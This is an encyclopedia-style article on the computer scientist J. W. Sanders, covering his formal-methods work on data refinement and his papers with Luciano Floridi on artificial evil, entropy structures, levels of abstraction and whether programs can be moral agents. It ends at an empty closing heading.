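# J. W. Sanders: formal methods, and the ethics of artificial agents with Luciano Floridi

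## Career and research on proving programs correct

Jeff W. Sanders, who also publishes as J. W. Sanders, is a mathematician turned computer scientist. He works in formal methods, the use of mathematics and logic to specify computer systems and prove that they behave as specified. Readers of machine ethics, the study of whether and how machines can act rightly or wrongly, usually know him from "On the Morality of Artificial Agents" (2004), which he wrote with the philosopher Luciano Floridi. The paper argues that a program or robot can be a moral agent without having a mind. Sanders's page on dblp, an online bibliography of computer science, has 59 records from 1986 to 2024. Only one is an article with Floridi, and most of the others concern programs and proofs. The ethics papers borrow from that work by describing agents through states and changes of state.

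### Posts in Oxford, Macau and Cape Town

Sanders studied pure mathematics, earning an honours degree from Monash University in Melbourne and a PhD from the Australian National University. His doctorate was in abstract harmonic analysis, which extends the idea of splitting a signal into simple waves to more general mathematical settings. In 1986 he became University Lecturer in Computation at Oxford and Tutorial Fellow at one of its colleges, Lady Margaret Hall. *Artificial Evil and the Foundation of Computer Ethics* lists his interests as the specification and derivation of hardware and software, concurrency, probability, security, quantum computation, "and more recently ethical issues".

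From Oxford he went to the United Nations University's International Institute for Software Technology (UNU-IIST) in Macau, which trained young computer scientists from developing countries. The year of the move is uncertain, but he was probably there by 2008. UNU-IIST named him in an undated advertisement for postdoctoral researchers as a Principal Research Fellow and leader of a joint group with the University of Macau, and the university dates the group's project, PEARL, to 2008–2011. The project was about building systems from the top down. UNU-IIST's *Vacancy Announcement* describes this as a series of designs that starts with a specification and ends with a working implementation, where each design has to agree with its neighbour.

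Sanders joined the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences (AIMS), a postgraduate teaching and research centre in Cape Town, as Academic Director in February 2012, according to its *Annual Report 2011/2012* (2012). He had already taught there several times. He still held the post in the 2015–16 academic year, when he was also supervising student projects on time in distributed systems and on big data, according to AIMS South Africa's *Annual Report 2016* (2016). AIMS South Africa's *Annual Report 2017* (2017) shows that a year later he was teaching Python and a course called "Designing Algorithms".

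By 2022–23 Simukai Utete was academic director, and Sanders was giving a new course, "Applying logic", which ran for three weeks in December 2022. The outline in AIMS South Africa's *2023 Annual Report* (2023) covers propositional, predicate and modal logic (the logic of what must or might be true), with a case study for each technique, and ends with examples from machine learning and security. The institute then opened a master's stream in AI for science. Camara (2023) reported in *AIMS South Africa Newsletter October 2023* that its students had completed Sanders's course "Formal Methods & Functional Programming".

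His current position is unclear. AIMS South Africa's *Annual Report 2023-2024* (2024) names two other people as academic directors. Its undated staff profile describes him as a Senior Resident Researcher, and dblp lists a paper of his from 2024.

The same profile gives his reason for working on programs. Most modelling at AIMS concerns finance, biology and astronomy, where quantities change smoothly and calculus applies. Sanders holds that information systems are just as dominant and complex, but that they change in discrete steps and so need mathematical logic and discrete mathematics instead of calculus.

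### Specifications, states and refinement

Discreteness matters for safety too. A bridge that carries ten tonnes will carry nine, but a program that handles the inputs 9 and 11 correctly may still crash on 10. A proof can rule out such a crash even when there are infinitely many possible inputs, which no number of successful tests can do.

Proving a program correct means proving that it meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, but not how. A specification might begin with "Report the mean of the numbers entered so far." The state of a program is the values of all its variables at one moment, and an operation, such as entering a number, changes the state. Formal methods researchers often treat an operation as a relation, meaning a set of pairs, each made up of a state before the operation and a state that may follow it.

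When one before-state occurs in several pairs, the operation is nondeterministic, which means the specification allows more than one outcome and the programmer can choose between them. Suppose the program has to report the mean as a whole number, and the specification allows rounding in either direction. If the mean is 6.5, both 6 and 7 are acceptable. Refinement means replacing a description of a system with a more concrete one that allows no behaviour the first forbids. A program that always rounds up is a refinement of this specification, but a program that reports 8 for a mean of 6.5 is not.

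In terms of relations, this means that every pair in the program's relation C must also be in the specification's relation A, written C ⊆ A. The empty relation has no pairs, so every specification contains it, and a program that never produced a result would count as a refinement of every specification. One way to avoid this is to consider only total relations, where every before-state has at least one after-state. Then C ⊆ A means that C is at least as deterministic as A, which is what an engineer wants.

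### Data refinement

All this assumes that the program and the specification use the same variables, which they usually don't. A specification might use a mapping from names to values, while the program uses bitmaps, page tables and file blocks because a computer can store and update those efficiently. The two then have different kinds of states, so comparing pairs directly makes no sense. This is the problem of data refinement. *Data Refinement Refined* (1986), by He, Hoare and Sanders, addresses it and is the earliest of Sanders's papers that dblp lists.

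They define a data type as four things:

- a set of possible states;
- an initialisation, which takes data from the outside world and sets up a starting state;
- a family of operations on the states;
- a finalisation, which turns the last state into a result for the outside world.

A complete program begins with initialisation, runs some combination of the operations and ends with finalisation. The user never sees the states in between. Suppose an abstract type A (the specification) and a concrete type C (the implementation) have operations with matching names. C refines A if every result that a complete program can give on C is one that the same program could give on A.

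That is the right definition, but an awkward one to use, since there are infinitely many complete programs. He and colleagues replace it with a short list of checks, using what they call a simulation: a relation between the states of the two descriptions. It records which concrete states can stand for which abstract ones. Write CI and AI for the two initialisations, CF and AF for the finalisations, Ci and Ai for the operations with name i, and a semicolon for "and then". A relation R from abstract to concrete states is a *downwards simulation* if it passes these checks:

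- **Start:** CI ⊆ AI ; R. Every starting state of C matches some starting state of A.
- **Step:** R ; Ci ⊆ Ai ; R, for each i. If two states match and C takes a step, A can take the step of the same name and reach a state that matches again.
- **Finish:** R ; CF ⊆ AF. If two states match, any result that C returns is one that A could have returned.

A program with a single operation shows why these checks are enough. The start check lets us replace CI by AI ; R, so CI ; Ci ; CF lies inside AI ; R ; Ci ; CF. The step check lets us replace R ; Ci by Ai ; R, which gives AI ; Ai ; R ; CF. The finish check lets us replace R ; CF by AF, which gives AI ; Ai ; AF, the same program on the abstract type. A longer program repeats the step check for each operation, and the general proof is by induction on the structure of the program. The proof therefore needs one check for each of the type's operations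 plus two more, however many programs use the type.

### An example: sum and count

A specification might store every number entered in a list and report the list's mean, while the program stores only the numbers' sum and count. After the user enters 4, 6 and 11, the list is [4, 6, 11] and the program holds (21, 3). Both give the mean 7. Entering 5 next changes these to [4, 6, 11, 5] and (26, 4), and both give 6.5.

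These two tests don't show what happens with the next number. For a proof, we let R match a list L with a pair (s, n) whenever L contains n numbers that add up to s, and then we go through the checks.

- **Start:** The specification begins with the empty list and the program with (0, 0). The empty list has sum 0 and length 0, so they match.
- **Step:** Suppose L matches (s, n) and the user enters a number x. The program moves to (s + x, n + 1). The specification adds x to the end of L, which gives a list with sum s + x and length n + 1. These match too.
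- **Finish:** The program reports s/n. Since s is the sum of L and n is its length, this is the mean of L. (If n is 0 there is no mean, and both descriptions should give the same message, say "no data".)

The argument assumes nothing about x or about how long L is, so it covers every sequence of entries that anyone could type.

The proof fails when the program is wrong. If the programmer forgets to increase the count, entering 5 takes (21, 3) to (26, 3), which doesn't match a list of four numbers. The step check therefore fails, and no one has to run the program to find the error. Overflow is a subtler way for the step check to fail. On many machines a sum that grows past some maximum wraps round to a negative number, so the stored sum is no longer s + x. The proof above holds for exact arithmetic. To use it on a real machine, one has to add a limit on the inputs to the specification or choose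 a representation of numbers that can't overflow.

This example would have been a problem for the older technique. In 1972 Tony Hoare, one of Sanders's two co-authors, had proposed using an abstraction function, which takes each concrete state to the one abstract state it stands for. No such function exists here, because the pair (21, 3) stands for [4, 6, 11], [7, 7, 7] and infinitely many other lists. Under the Vienna Development Method (VDM), which built on Hoare's proposal, the fault would lie with the specification, because it distinguishes between states that no user could tell apart. For example, [4, 6, 11] and [7, 7, 7] will keep producing equal means whatever numbers are added next.

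He and his colleagues drop this demand, along with VDM's demand that the concrete type be able to represent every abstract value. Their downwards rule works wherever the VDM rule does and in some cases where it doesn't. This seems like a gain for whoever writes the specification. A list of all the numbers is the plainest way to say what a mean is, and the writer shouldn't have to guess how somebody will later choose to store the data.

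An engineer can use R to calculate what a program's operations must do, as well as to check a finished program. Given the abstract operation and R, there is a weakest (that is, most permissive) concrete operation that passes the step check, and He and colleagues give a formula for it. Under the formula, the concrete operation may go from state c to state c′ exactly when every abstract state that matches c can step to one that matches c′. For example, if c = (21, 3) and the entry is 5, every list of three numbers with sum 21 becomes a list of four numbers with sum 26, so the only permitted c′ is (26, 4). If c = (5, 0), no list matches, because a list with no entries can't have sum 5. The formula then lets the program do anything, which is harmless because the program never reaches that state. A year later, Hoare, He and Sanders took this further in *Prespecification in data refinement* (1987),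 which presents two methods for calculating each concrete operation in this way from a single simulation relation.

### Why one kind of simulation is not enough

The list and the sum-and-count pair are both deterministic. With nondeterminism, a downwards simulation may not exist even though the program is perfectly correct.

A specification might toss a coin at the start, keep the result hidden, and have one operation, "reveal", which shows the result on a display. A program could instead start with a blank display and toss the coin only when the user first asks for a reveal. The display doesn't change after that, and the final result is what it shows at the end. The program refines the specification because no user can tell the two apart. In both cases, the display is blank before the first reveal and shows either heads or tails afterwards.

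No downwards simulation works here, because it would have to fix a match before the program has made its choice. The program's starting state has to match some starting state of the specification. If the hidden coin in that state is heads, the program's coin can still land tails when the program reveals it, but the specification can only reveal heads. "Tails on display" would then have to match "heads on display", and the finish check fails. Starting from a hidden tails fails in the same way.

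For such cases He and colleagues have an *upwards simulation*, a relation S that runs the other way, from concrete states to abstract ones. (S also has to satisfy a finiteness condition.) Its checks are

- **Start:** CI ; S ⊆ AI
- **Step:** Ci ; S ⊆ S ; Ai, for each i
- **Finish:** CF ⊆ S ; AF

The proof works backwards from the end of the program to the beginning, so how S matches a state can depend on what happens later. In the coin example, S matches the program's blank display with both of the specification's hidden results. If the program later shows tails, S matches that state with the one where the specification shows tails. The specification can reach that state because its hidden coin could have been tails from the start, so all the checks succeed.

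The main theorems are that each kind of simulation is *sound* and that the two together are *complete*. Soundness means that if a simulation of either kind exists, then C refines A. Completeness means that whenever C refines A, simulations exist that prove it, though it may take one of each kind. The proof of completeness constructs an intermediate data type whose states are, roughly, sets of abstract states. Where the specification tosses its coin early, the new type records that the coin could have landed either way, so it has no choices left to make along the way. An upwards simulation connects this type to the specification, and a downwards simulation connects the program to it. It also follows that a downwards simulation alone is enough when the specification is deterministic, as with the list of numbers.

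Completeness means that the two rules are enough to prove any correct program correct. If an engineer can't find a proof, either the program is wrong or the engineer hasn't found the right relation yet, which may still be hard to find. The theorem assumes that relations are total. In some specification languages, a partial relation means that the system refuses an operation outside its domain. Under that reading, the usual versions of the two rules are not jointly complete, although parts of the literature had said that they were.

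### Laws, secrets, probability and quantum programs

Sanders explored how far this way of thinking extends in much of what he published over the next fourteen years. Some of this work was close to engineering practice, such as the incremental specification of the sliding-window protocol he wrote with Karen Paliwoda (1991). Computers use this protocol to deliver messages reliably and in order over a faulty connection. Other papers changed what counts as a program or as correct behaviour.

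"Laws of Programming" (1987), which has nine authors with Hoare as the first, is about algebra. A law of programming is an equation that holds for all programs, in the way that x + y = y + x holds for all numbers. If programs are relations, many such laws follow from set theory. A nondeterministic choice between programs Q and R is the union of their relations, Q ∪ R, and so

P ; (Q ∪ R) = (P ; Q) ∪ (P ; R).

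On the left the choice comes after P has run, and on the right it comes before. By this law, the possible results are the same either way, as in the coin example. With enough laws of this kind, a programmer can turn a clear but slow program into a fast one by rewriting it step by step, much as one simplifies an expression in school algebra.

Security is harder to ensure because refining a specification into a program can destroy it. In 1991 Sanders and John Graham-Cumming published "On the Refinement of Non-Interference". Non-interference is the requirement that what one user does or knows makes no difference to what another user without clearance can see. Suppose a system holds a secret bit and shows a bit to the public. The specification allows the public bit to be 0 or 1, whatever the secret is. A program that always shows the secret bit is a refinement of this specification, since it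 only ever shows 0 or 1, but it reveals the secret completely. Ordinary refinement preserves properties that one can check on a single run of a program, but secrecy depends on comparing runs with different secrets, so refinement needs extra conditions to preserve it.

In "Refinement-Oriented Probability for CSP" (1996), Carroll Morgan, Annabelle McIver, Karen Seidel and Sanders worked on adding probability to CSP (Communicating Sequential Processes), a notation for systems whose parts run at the same time and exchange messages. Probabilistic choice runs one process with probability p and another with probability 1 − p. It behaves differently from nondeterministic choice under refinement. A program that always gives heads is a valid refinement of a specification that allows heads or tails, but not of one that requires heads with probability one half. Designers therefore need a way to specify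 probabilities, and refinement must preserve them.

Quantum programs raise the same issue, since measuring a quantum bit generally gives a random result. A bit in an equal mixture (a superposition) of 0 and 1 yields each with probability one half, so preparing such a bit and measuring it is a correct way to implement "produce a fair random bit". Proving even this requires a theory of refinement that handles probability. Sanders and Paolo Zuliani published "Quantum Programming" in 2000, a year after Sanders's first paper with Floridi. His AIMS profile describes quantum computing as one of the cases where understanding older kinds of program helped when a new kind arrived.

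## The first papers with Luciano Floridi, 1999 to 2001

Sanders's first paper on ethics came out in December 1999. There seems to be no published account of how he met Floridi, but they were probably colleagues in Oxford's sub-faculty of Computation. Sanders was then a lecturer in computation. According to the author notes in *Artificial Evil and the Foundation of Computer Ethics* (2001), Floridi was a research fellow in philosophy at Wolfson College and belonged to the sub-faculties of both Philosophy and Computation.

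### How the collaboration began

Floridi had the central idea before he and Sanders wrote together. In December 1998 he gave a talk at the London School of Economics that became *Does Information Have a Moral Worth in Itself?* (1999). He argued that everything, seen as a bundle of information, has at least a little moral worth, and that evil processes are those that increase entropy. By entropy he meant the loss of form, pattern or content, and he described it only in words. But he was already borrowing from software design, treating the agent (whoever acts) and the patient (whatever is acted on) as "objects" in the programmer's sense, packages of data and procedures that respond to messages. He thanked Richard Keshen and Rondo Keele in the acknowledgements, but not Sanders.

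In *Entropy as Evil in Information Ethics* (1999), Floridi and Sanders defined entropy mathematically. They credit the idea of using entropy to Floridi's earlier work. The paper appeared in an issue of the journal *Etica & Politica* that Floridi edited. In July 2000 they took their work on artificial evil to a conference at Dartmouth College, and that September Sanders's research group at Oxford issued a technical report, *Two papers on the foundations of computer ethics* (2000). According to dblp, Sanders also reviewed Floridi's textbook *Philosophy and Computing* for the journal *Minds and Machines* in 2001. He was not a neutral reviewer, since he and Floridi had been co-authors for over a year.

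The Information Ethics Group was a collaboration between their two departments, computing and the Faculty of Philosophy, according to the University of Oxford's page *Oxford University Research Group on the Philosophy of Information*, which dates the group's work to the mid-nineties. Floridi listed the group among his affiliations in a slightly later paper, *On the Intrinsic Value of Information Objects and the Infosphere*, where he splits information ethics into two claims, that information objects can be moral agents and that they can be moral patients. He cites two joint papers with Sanders for the first claim and defends the second himself. This is the closest thing in print to a division of labour between them, but only a rough one, because the joint papers also discuss moral patients.

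### Evil without a culprit

In their 2001 paper, Floridi and Sanders define an evil action as one that does, or could do, severe and unnecessary damage to its patient, meaning whoever or whatever the action affects. Philosophers usually divide evil into moral evil, which comes from people (war, torture), and natural evil, which doesn't (earthquakes, disease). The boundary moves as technology improves. Floridi and Sanders would count a future death from smallpox as a moral evil, because people can now prevent it.

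Some harms fit neither heading well. Floridi and Sanders give the example of a hospital monitor that reboots during an operation because its software conflicts with other programs. To place such cases, they sort agents by whether people made them and whether they are autonomous. An autonomous agent has some control over its own states and actions, senses and responds to its surroundings, and pursues its goals without direct intervention from others. This definition is broad enough that a computer virus can meet it.

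| | Natural | Artificial |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | a person, an animal | a robot, an expert system, a software virus |
| Not autonomous | a flood, an earthquake | traffic, inflation, pollution |

Moral evil is then evil that a natural, autonomous agent does and is responsible for. Natural evil is evil from any other natural agent, such as a flood or a dog. Evil from anything in the right-hand column is *artificial evil*. It isn't natural evil, because these agents exist only through human ingenuity, but showing that it isn't moral evil is harder.

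Floridi and Sanders accept that the maker of an artificial agent is to blame for what it does if the agent is not autonomous. Pollution, for example, depends directly on what people do, so people have to answer for it. Floridi and Sanders compare the makers of autonomous agents to parents, who may deserve part of the blame for what a child does, though we don't normally pass the child's guilt on to them.

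The comparison needs support, since programmers write their programs line by line and parents have no such control over a child. Floridi and Sanders argue that a program may make random choices, and that someone who hands over a coin is hardly responsible for the decisions other people make by tossing it. A program may also change with experience. Their example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, whose programmers couldn't explain its play in the terms chess players use. (The example is doubtful, because Deep Blue relied mainly on searching huge numbers of positions, which it scored with a formula its engineers had tuned.) Floridi and Sanders also point out that a web page can download and run a program without the user noticing, in which case there is no sale and perhaps no specification that anyone has promised to meet.

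The makers still bear some responsibility. The coin argument applies to how the coin lands, but anyone who lets a coin toss control a ventilator is responsible for that decision. Floridi later wrote in *Information Ethics* (2008) that engineers will be responsible for what they design and how they design it, and that perhaps people should never build certain kinds of artefact.

A narrower version of the reply seems right. There can be evil actions for which nobody is to blame, because a program can do damage that none of its makers intended or could have foreseen, and the program can't be blamed either. Floridi and Sanders compare such programs to pets, which can do a great deal of harm but lack the intelligence and freedom to be responsible for it.

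They expected this problem to grow. In 2001 they thought that people might never build truly intelligent agents but could certainly give them "plenty of autonomy and interactivity", and that the risk lay in this imbalance. Their guess about intelligence looks dated now, but the worry doesn't depend on it, because an agent at any level of ability can have more freedom than it has the judgement to handle. They concluded that someone would have to enforce something like Asimov's Laws of Robotics to keep the digital world safe. In Isaac Asimov's stories, these laws require a robot to avoid harming people, to obey orders unless doing so would harm someone, and to protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two laws.

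The closest thing to such laws in their own work is a set of four that the 1999 paper takes from Floridi. Under these, agents ought not to cause entropy, and ought to prevent it, remove it, and promote the welfare of information by increasing its quantity, quality and variety. An agent can't follow these laws until someone defines what counts as entropy.

### Entropy structures

In physics, entropy has one definition for every system. Floridi and Sanders wanted one that could vary with the situation, because the same change to a computer's files may be welcome in one case and the work of a virus in another. They follow the practice of formal methods and describe a piece of cyberspace, which could be a text editor or a whole network, as a set of states with operations that change them. An entropy structure then consists of

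- the set X of all the states that the system can be in;
- an ordering ≤ on X, where x ≤ x′ means that x′ is at least as bad as x;
- a relation ~, where x ~ x′ means that each state is at least as bad as the other, so that they are equally bad.

The ordering has to be a *pre-order*. This means that every state is at least as bad as itself, and that if z is at least as bad as y and y is at least as bad as x, then z is at least as bad as x. The easiest way to get one is to give each state a number, using a *level function* λ, and count higher numbers as worse.

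Suppose a computer holds 100 useful records and 20 unreachable ones, which take up space although no program can find them any more. We can write this state as (100, 20), or (u, g) in general. If we decide that losing a useful record is exactly as bad as keeping an unreachable one, we can use

λ(u, g) = (100 − u) + g.

The store starts at level 20. A garbage collector, a routine program that clears unreachable data, leaves (100, 0), which has level 0. A virus that deletes 40 useful records leaves (60, 20), which has level 60. Both programs delete records, but the garbage collector makes the state better and the virus makes it worse.

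In the 2001 paper, an action is evil if at least one of its transitions leads to a worse state, and good if none does. The transition from (100, 20) to (60, 20) is enough to show that the virus is evil. Showing that the garbage collector is good requires a proof that covers every store. By its specification, the collector takes every state (u, g) to (u, 0), so the level goes from (100 − u) + g to 100 − u. Since g is never negative, the level never rises, and no transition leads to a worse state.

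Under the 1999 definitions, showing that an action is good is very close to proving that a program is correct. A good action is a relation between states that lies inside the relation "the state afterwards is no worse than the state before". Refinement also requires one relation to lie inside another, so a good action refines the specification "don't make things worse".

The 1999 definition of evil contains a slip. Floridi and Sanders call an action evil if it can lead from a state x to a state x′ with x ≤ x′, meaning that x′ is at least as bad as x. An action that changes nothing would therefore count as evil. The 2001 wording fixes this by requiring the later state to be strictly worse.

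More strangely, one bad transition makes an action evil, however rare it is and however small the damage. Floridi and Sanders defend this as intuitive, and it is how proofs work, since one counterexample refutes a theorem. It seems too strict for ethics. By this definition, a backup program that loses a single record in freak circumstances is evil, just as the virus is. The words "severe and unnecessary" in their informal definition have no counterpart in the formal one. They can still rank some actions. In the 1999 paper, one action is more evil than another if, from any given state, it leads to a state at least as bad.

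Floridi and Sanders argue that an ethics of software needs the same rigour as proofs of correctness, because programs are too complex for tests or informal arguments to settle whether they are ethical or correct. Working out every consequence of an action isn't practical, since the number of states multiplies as components are combined. If one component has p states and another has q, the two together have pq. An entropy structure simplifies the task by following only an action's effect on the ordering. Even so, they point out, no algorithm could answer every yes-or-no question about the ethics of programs, because one such question can encode the Halting Problem (whether a given program will ever stop), which no algorithm can solve in general.

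### Where the value judgement enters

The proof about the garbage collector depends on our choice of λ, and that choice is a value judgement. An investigator who hopes to recover deleted evidence wants to keep the unreachable records. For her, a better level function is (100 − u) + (20 − g), which the garbage collector raises from 0 to 20, so the same program is now evil.

Whether a change counts as an improvement also depends on the weights, and we can't work out the right weights by mathematics alone. Suppose a cleaning program removes all 20 unreachable records but also destroys 10 useful ones, leaving (90, 0). With our first level function, the level falls from 20 to 10, so the change is an improvement. If a useful record matters ten times as much as an unreachable one, λ becomes 10(100 − u) + g, and the level rises from 20 to 100.

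Floridi and Sanders hold that the contents of cyberspace are objective but that our evaluation of them is subjective. They imagine a lawsuit in which the two sides first agree on an ordering, perhaps with the judge's help. The plaintiff then looks for an example in which the action increases entropy, and the defendant tries to prove that there isn't one. In a real case, the two sides would presumably argue mostly about the ordering.

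In their own analysis of a virus, Floridi and Sanders compare the computer's actual state with the state its specification requires, and λ counts the bits that differ. A virus raises λ even while dormant, because its code is already an incorrect part of the state. They admit that the count is a poor guide to severity, since a single wrong bit in certain places can have unpredictable consequences. Another problem is that the method depends on the specification being right. A surveillance system that works exactly as specified has no wrong bits, whatever one thinks of its purpose.

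### Can information be a victim?

With an ordering, one can call an action evil even if no person or animal suffers from it. Floridi and Sanders also conclude that an artificial agent can be a victim of evil and so has moral standing. This conclusion is part of information ethics, Floridi's theory that information entities as such can be harmed and so deserve some moral consideration.

In *Do We Have Moral Duties Towards Information Objects?* (2008), the philosopher Philip Brey rejects the argument for that theory. Floridi had noted that many people respect some lifeless things, such as great rocks in a landscape or objects of cultural heritage. The least these things have in common is that they are information objects, so he inferred that all information objects have some value in themselves. Brey agrees that the rocks deserve respect, but thinks the reason may be what they mean to people,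 just as we respect a gift someone received from a lover for that person's sake. He adds that if things have value simply as information, the theory seems to make a human being no more valuable than a vat of toxic waste.

Floridi replied that this worth is minimal and that other considerations can easily override it. Everything can have some worth without having equal worth, just as all physical things have a size but differ in size. Environmental ethics values every form of life and can still make culling a duty. He also argued that we should treat things as worthy of respect until someone shows otherwise, because we need not fear respecting the universe too much.

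This answers the objection that everything counts equally, but it doesn't explain why a person matters more than toxic waste. Both are information, so being information can't be the reason. Respecting more things also leaves less for people, since even a slight duty to preserve old files uses time and money that could go to them.

Entropy structures don't depend on who is right here. Brey thinks we should respect objects for their value to people, and an ordering can record what people value as well as what is good for information. For the same reason, an entropy structure can't show that a program is a victim. Floridi and Sanders observe that the orderings typically use concepts visible only from outside the system. The virus leaves the store in a worse state by its owner's standards, but the mathematics doesn't show that this state is worse for the store itself.

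## Levels of abstraction and moral agency without a mind

The verdict on the virus depended on which features of the computer we chose to record. In *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) argued that people should make this choice explicit by listing the features they have in mind, and the values each can take, before they argue about what a system is or does. The same year, they applied this method to the question of whether a program can be a moral agent.

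### Observables, levels and gradients

A *typed variable* is a name together with its type, the set of values it may take. It becomes an *observable* once someone states which feature of the system it represents. Suppose two researchers use the variable h for a person's height, one in feet and the other in metres. The typed variables are the same, but the observables differ, because a person's height has a different value in each.

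A *level of abstraction* (LoA) is a finite, non-empty set of observables. For a wine, a taster's level includes colour and acidity, a buyer's consists of maker, vintage and price, and a cellar manager's includes serving temperature and the number of bottles left. The choice of level determines which questions one can ask. The buyer's level doesn't include acidity, so one can't ask at that level whether the wine is sour.

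Some combinations of values never occur. Four traffic lights at a crossing, each red, amber or green, give 81 combinations, but working lights never all show green at once. A *behaviour* is a condition on the observables that picks out the combinations that can occur in the system.

A level can leave out so much that an orderly system looks random. Floridi and Sanders imagine someone who watches chess along the files (the columns running from player to player) and can't see the ranks (the rows that cross them). In this "files-chess", a rook that moves along its file seems to stay still. A bishop going from c1 to e3 looks just like a rook going from c1 to e1, since both move from file c to file e. Some moves capture a piece and others don't, for no visible reason. A second viewer, who sees only ranks, is just as lost, but the two can recover the game by combining their records. The bishop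 moved from rank 1 to rank 3, while the rook stayed on rank 1. (The viewers do need to be able to tell identical pieces apart. Otherwise, white rooks on a1 and h8 give the same records as white rooks on a8 and h1.)

A *gradient of abstraction* connects several levels, each with its behaviour. A relation R states which observations at one level match which observations at another. Write p for the behaviour at a more abstract level and q for the behaviour at a more concrete one. For every concrete observation c, the definition requires that

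if q(c), then there is some a with R(a, c) and p(a).

Anything the concrete level allows must match something the abstract level allows. An abstract level might record a traffic light's colour, while the concrete level used by its builder records the wavelength. If R matches red with wavelengths from 620 to 750 nanometres, a lamp at 650 matches red. A lamp at 470 is blue and matches none of the traffic light's three colours, so the behaviour at the concrete level has to exclude it.

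This is deliberately very close to refinement. Floridi and Sanders explain that computer scientists use simulations to relate levels of abstraction. They themselves "take as a definition the property established by simulations", which is that the levels conform in their behaviour. They cite two books from 1998 for this, one by Hoare and He, with whom Sanders had written on data refinement.

For He and colleagues, conformity had to be proved, and a short list of checks was enough to prove it. The levels in a gradient conform by definition, but the definition doesn't supply any checks, so anyone who applies the method to a large system still has to find a way to show that two levels conform.

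The definition also needs a small correction. Levels that share no observables form what Floridi and Sanders call a disjoint gradient, where all the relations are empty. If R is empty, no c has a matching a, so the condition fails for everything that can happen. They presumably meant the condition to apply only where a relation connects two levels.

### When a system counts as an agent

People have never agreed on a definition of "agent". Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, think this is because they argue without fixing a level first. They treat the thing in question as a transition system, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them. At a given LoA, it is an agent if it has three properties:

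- **Interactivity:** it can respond to a stimulus by changing state.
- **Autonomy:** it can change state without a stimulus.
- **Adaptability:** it can change the rules by which it changes state.

Whether something is interactive depends only on the observables at the chosen level of abstraction. A rock isn't interactive when someone watches it for ten seconds from ten metres away, but it is at a level that covers centuries, because over that time it erodes.

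Their fullest example is Menace, a machine for learning noughts and crosses that Donald Michie built out of matchboxes and beads. It has about 300 boxes, one for each position it can face, and each bead's colour stands for a move. The operator finds the box for the current position, draws a bead at random and makes that move. After a loss, the operator removes one bead of the colour played from each box used in the game. After a draw, the operator replaces each bead played with two of the same colour, and after a win with four.

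If a box holds two red, two blue and two green beads, the chance of red is 1/3. If Menace plays red and loses the game, one of the five remaining beads is red, and the chance falls to 1/5. If it plays red and wins, the box then holds five red beads out of nine, and the chance rises to 5/9. After enough games, these changes stop Menace from losing.

Whether it is an agent depends on what we observe:

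| Level | Observables | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single game | the board at each turn and the result | yes | yes | no |
| Tournament | a long series of games | yes | yes | yes |
| System | the games, the beads and the operating instructions | yes | yes | no |

Someone who watches the tournament can work out that red has become more likely, and concludes that the rule has changed. Someone who also sees the beads finds that the rule is always "draw a bead at random" and that only the contents of the boxes, which are part of the state, have changed. Menace is therefore an agent only at the tournament level.

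Floridi and Sanders say the same about software that learns. It is an agent for a customer who can't see the code, but not for someone who reads it. This is an uncomfortable result, because if a company published its code, readers would have no reason to call the program an agent, even though it would treat everyone exactly as before. Likewise, if scientists found a fixed rule by which brains change with experience, people wouldn't be adaptable at the scientists' level of abstraction. Floridi and Sanders leave open whether anyone could ever describe a person in this way.

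Some unlikely things also meet the criteria. In *Levellism*, a swinging pendulum is autonomous at a level that leaves out gravity and air resistance. Floridi and Sanders add that it becomes adaptive once we include air resistance, and interactive once we hear it whistle through the air, so it then meets all three criteria. This is hard to reconcile with the treatment of Menace, which stopped being adaptable when we saw what was causing the change.

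### A threshold for good and evil

Floridi and Sanders call an agent a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. To judge its behaviour, they use a *threshold function*, which takes the values of all the observables and returns another value, typically a number. People agree on a maximum for this value, called the *tolerance*. The agent is morally good if all its actions keep the value within the tolerance, and evil if any action causes the value to exceed it.

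For an email filter, the function could be the percentage of messages it sorts wrongly. With a tolerance of 1%, a filter that gets 8 messages in 1,000 wrong is good, and one that gets 20 wrong is evil. Under the definition in their 2001 paper, a single misplaced message made the filter's action bad, so the threshold is much less strict. However, the threshold still treats a lost newsletter like a lost letter from a hospital, and choosing the tolerance takes a value judgement, as choosing a level function did.

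Even Menace can do wrong on this account. Floridi and Sanders imagine a company that sells it as the opponent in a computer game. If Menace still loses after an agreed number of practice games, customers may lose interest and the product may fail, so Menace has behaved unethically. They admit that the case is contrived. "Unethical" can also mean very little here, because the same fault could be described as failing to meet a specification with a deadline for learning.

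### Being a source of evil without being to blame

The main argument comes from a thought experiment in a hospital. Two agents, H and W, record a patient's condition, make decisions that nobody dictated, and revise their procedures based on earlier treatments. H kills the patient and W cures her. One is a human and the other a program, but we can't tell which is which from what we have observed. Floridi and Sanders conclude that if one is a moral agent, so is the other.

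Files-chess suggests what is wrong with this argument. A viewer who sees only files can't tell some bishop moves from rook moves, but the pieces still differ, and the viewer would need to see the ranks to tell those moves apart. Similarly, H and W look alike because the level of abstraction (LoA) has no observable for intention or understanding, and whether it should have one is the point in dispute. *Levels of abstraction and morality*, a critical chapter on Floridi and Sanders's work, comes close to this objection when it describes their moral agents as essentially systems viewed through a particular LoA.

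Floridi and Sanders reply that we have no reliable access to anyone's mental states, so an analysis should stick to what is observable. But their own definition of an observable doesn't require this, because in *Levellism* they allow observables that nobody can measure or perceive, including ones that exist only in a conceptual model. Courts also infer intentions from evidence when they distinguish murder from manslaughter. An analysis can leave out intentions for simplicity, but nothing in the method requires it to.

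Floridi and Sanders have a better argument, which doesn't depend on H and W. As in 2001, they accept that we can't blame a program for the harm it does. In their sense, an agent is *accountable* for a morally good or bad outcome if it is the source of that outcome. To be *responsible*, and so open to praise or blame, it must also have the right intentional states, such as meaning to do what it did. A search-and-rescue dog can save a life while treating the search as a game. Oedipus killed his father and married his mother despite trying to avoid both, so he was the source of these evils without being responsible for them. Parents correct small children long before the children can be responsible for anything.

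The distinction is sound, though "accountable" is an unfortunate word, since it usually means having to answer for something. The distinction also has practical uses. Floridi and Sanders propose dealing with harmful programs in ways that resemble how we censure people, by monitoring and modifying the program, moving it to a disconnected part of the network, or deleting it without a backup. They note that antivirus software already offers similar choices for infected files. But engineers also repair, disconnect and scrap dangerous lifts without first having to decide that a lift is a moral agent.

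### The people behind the program

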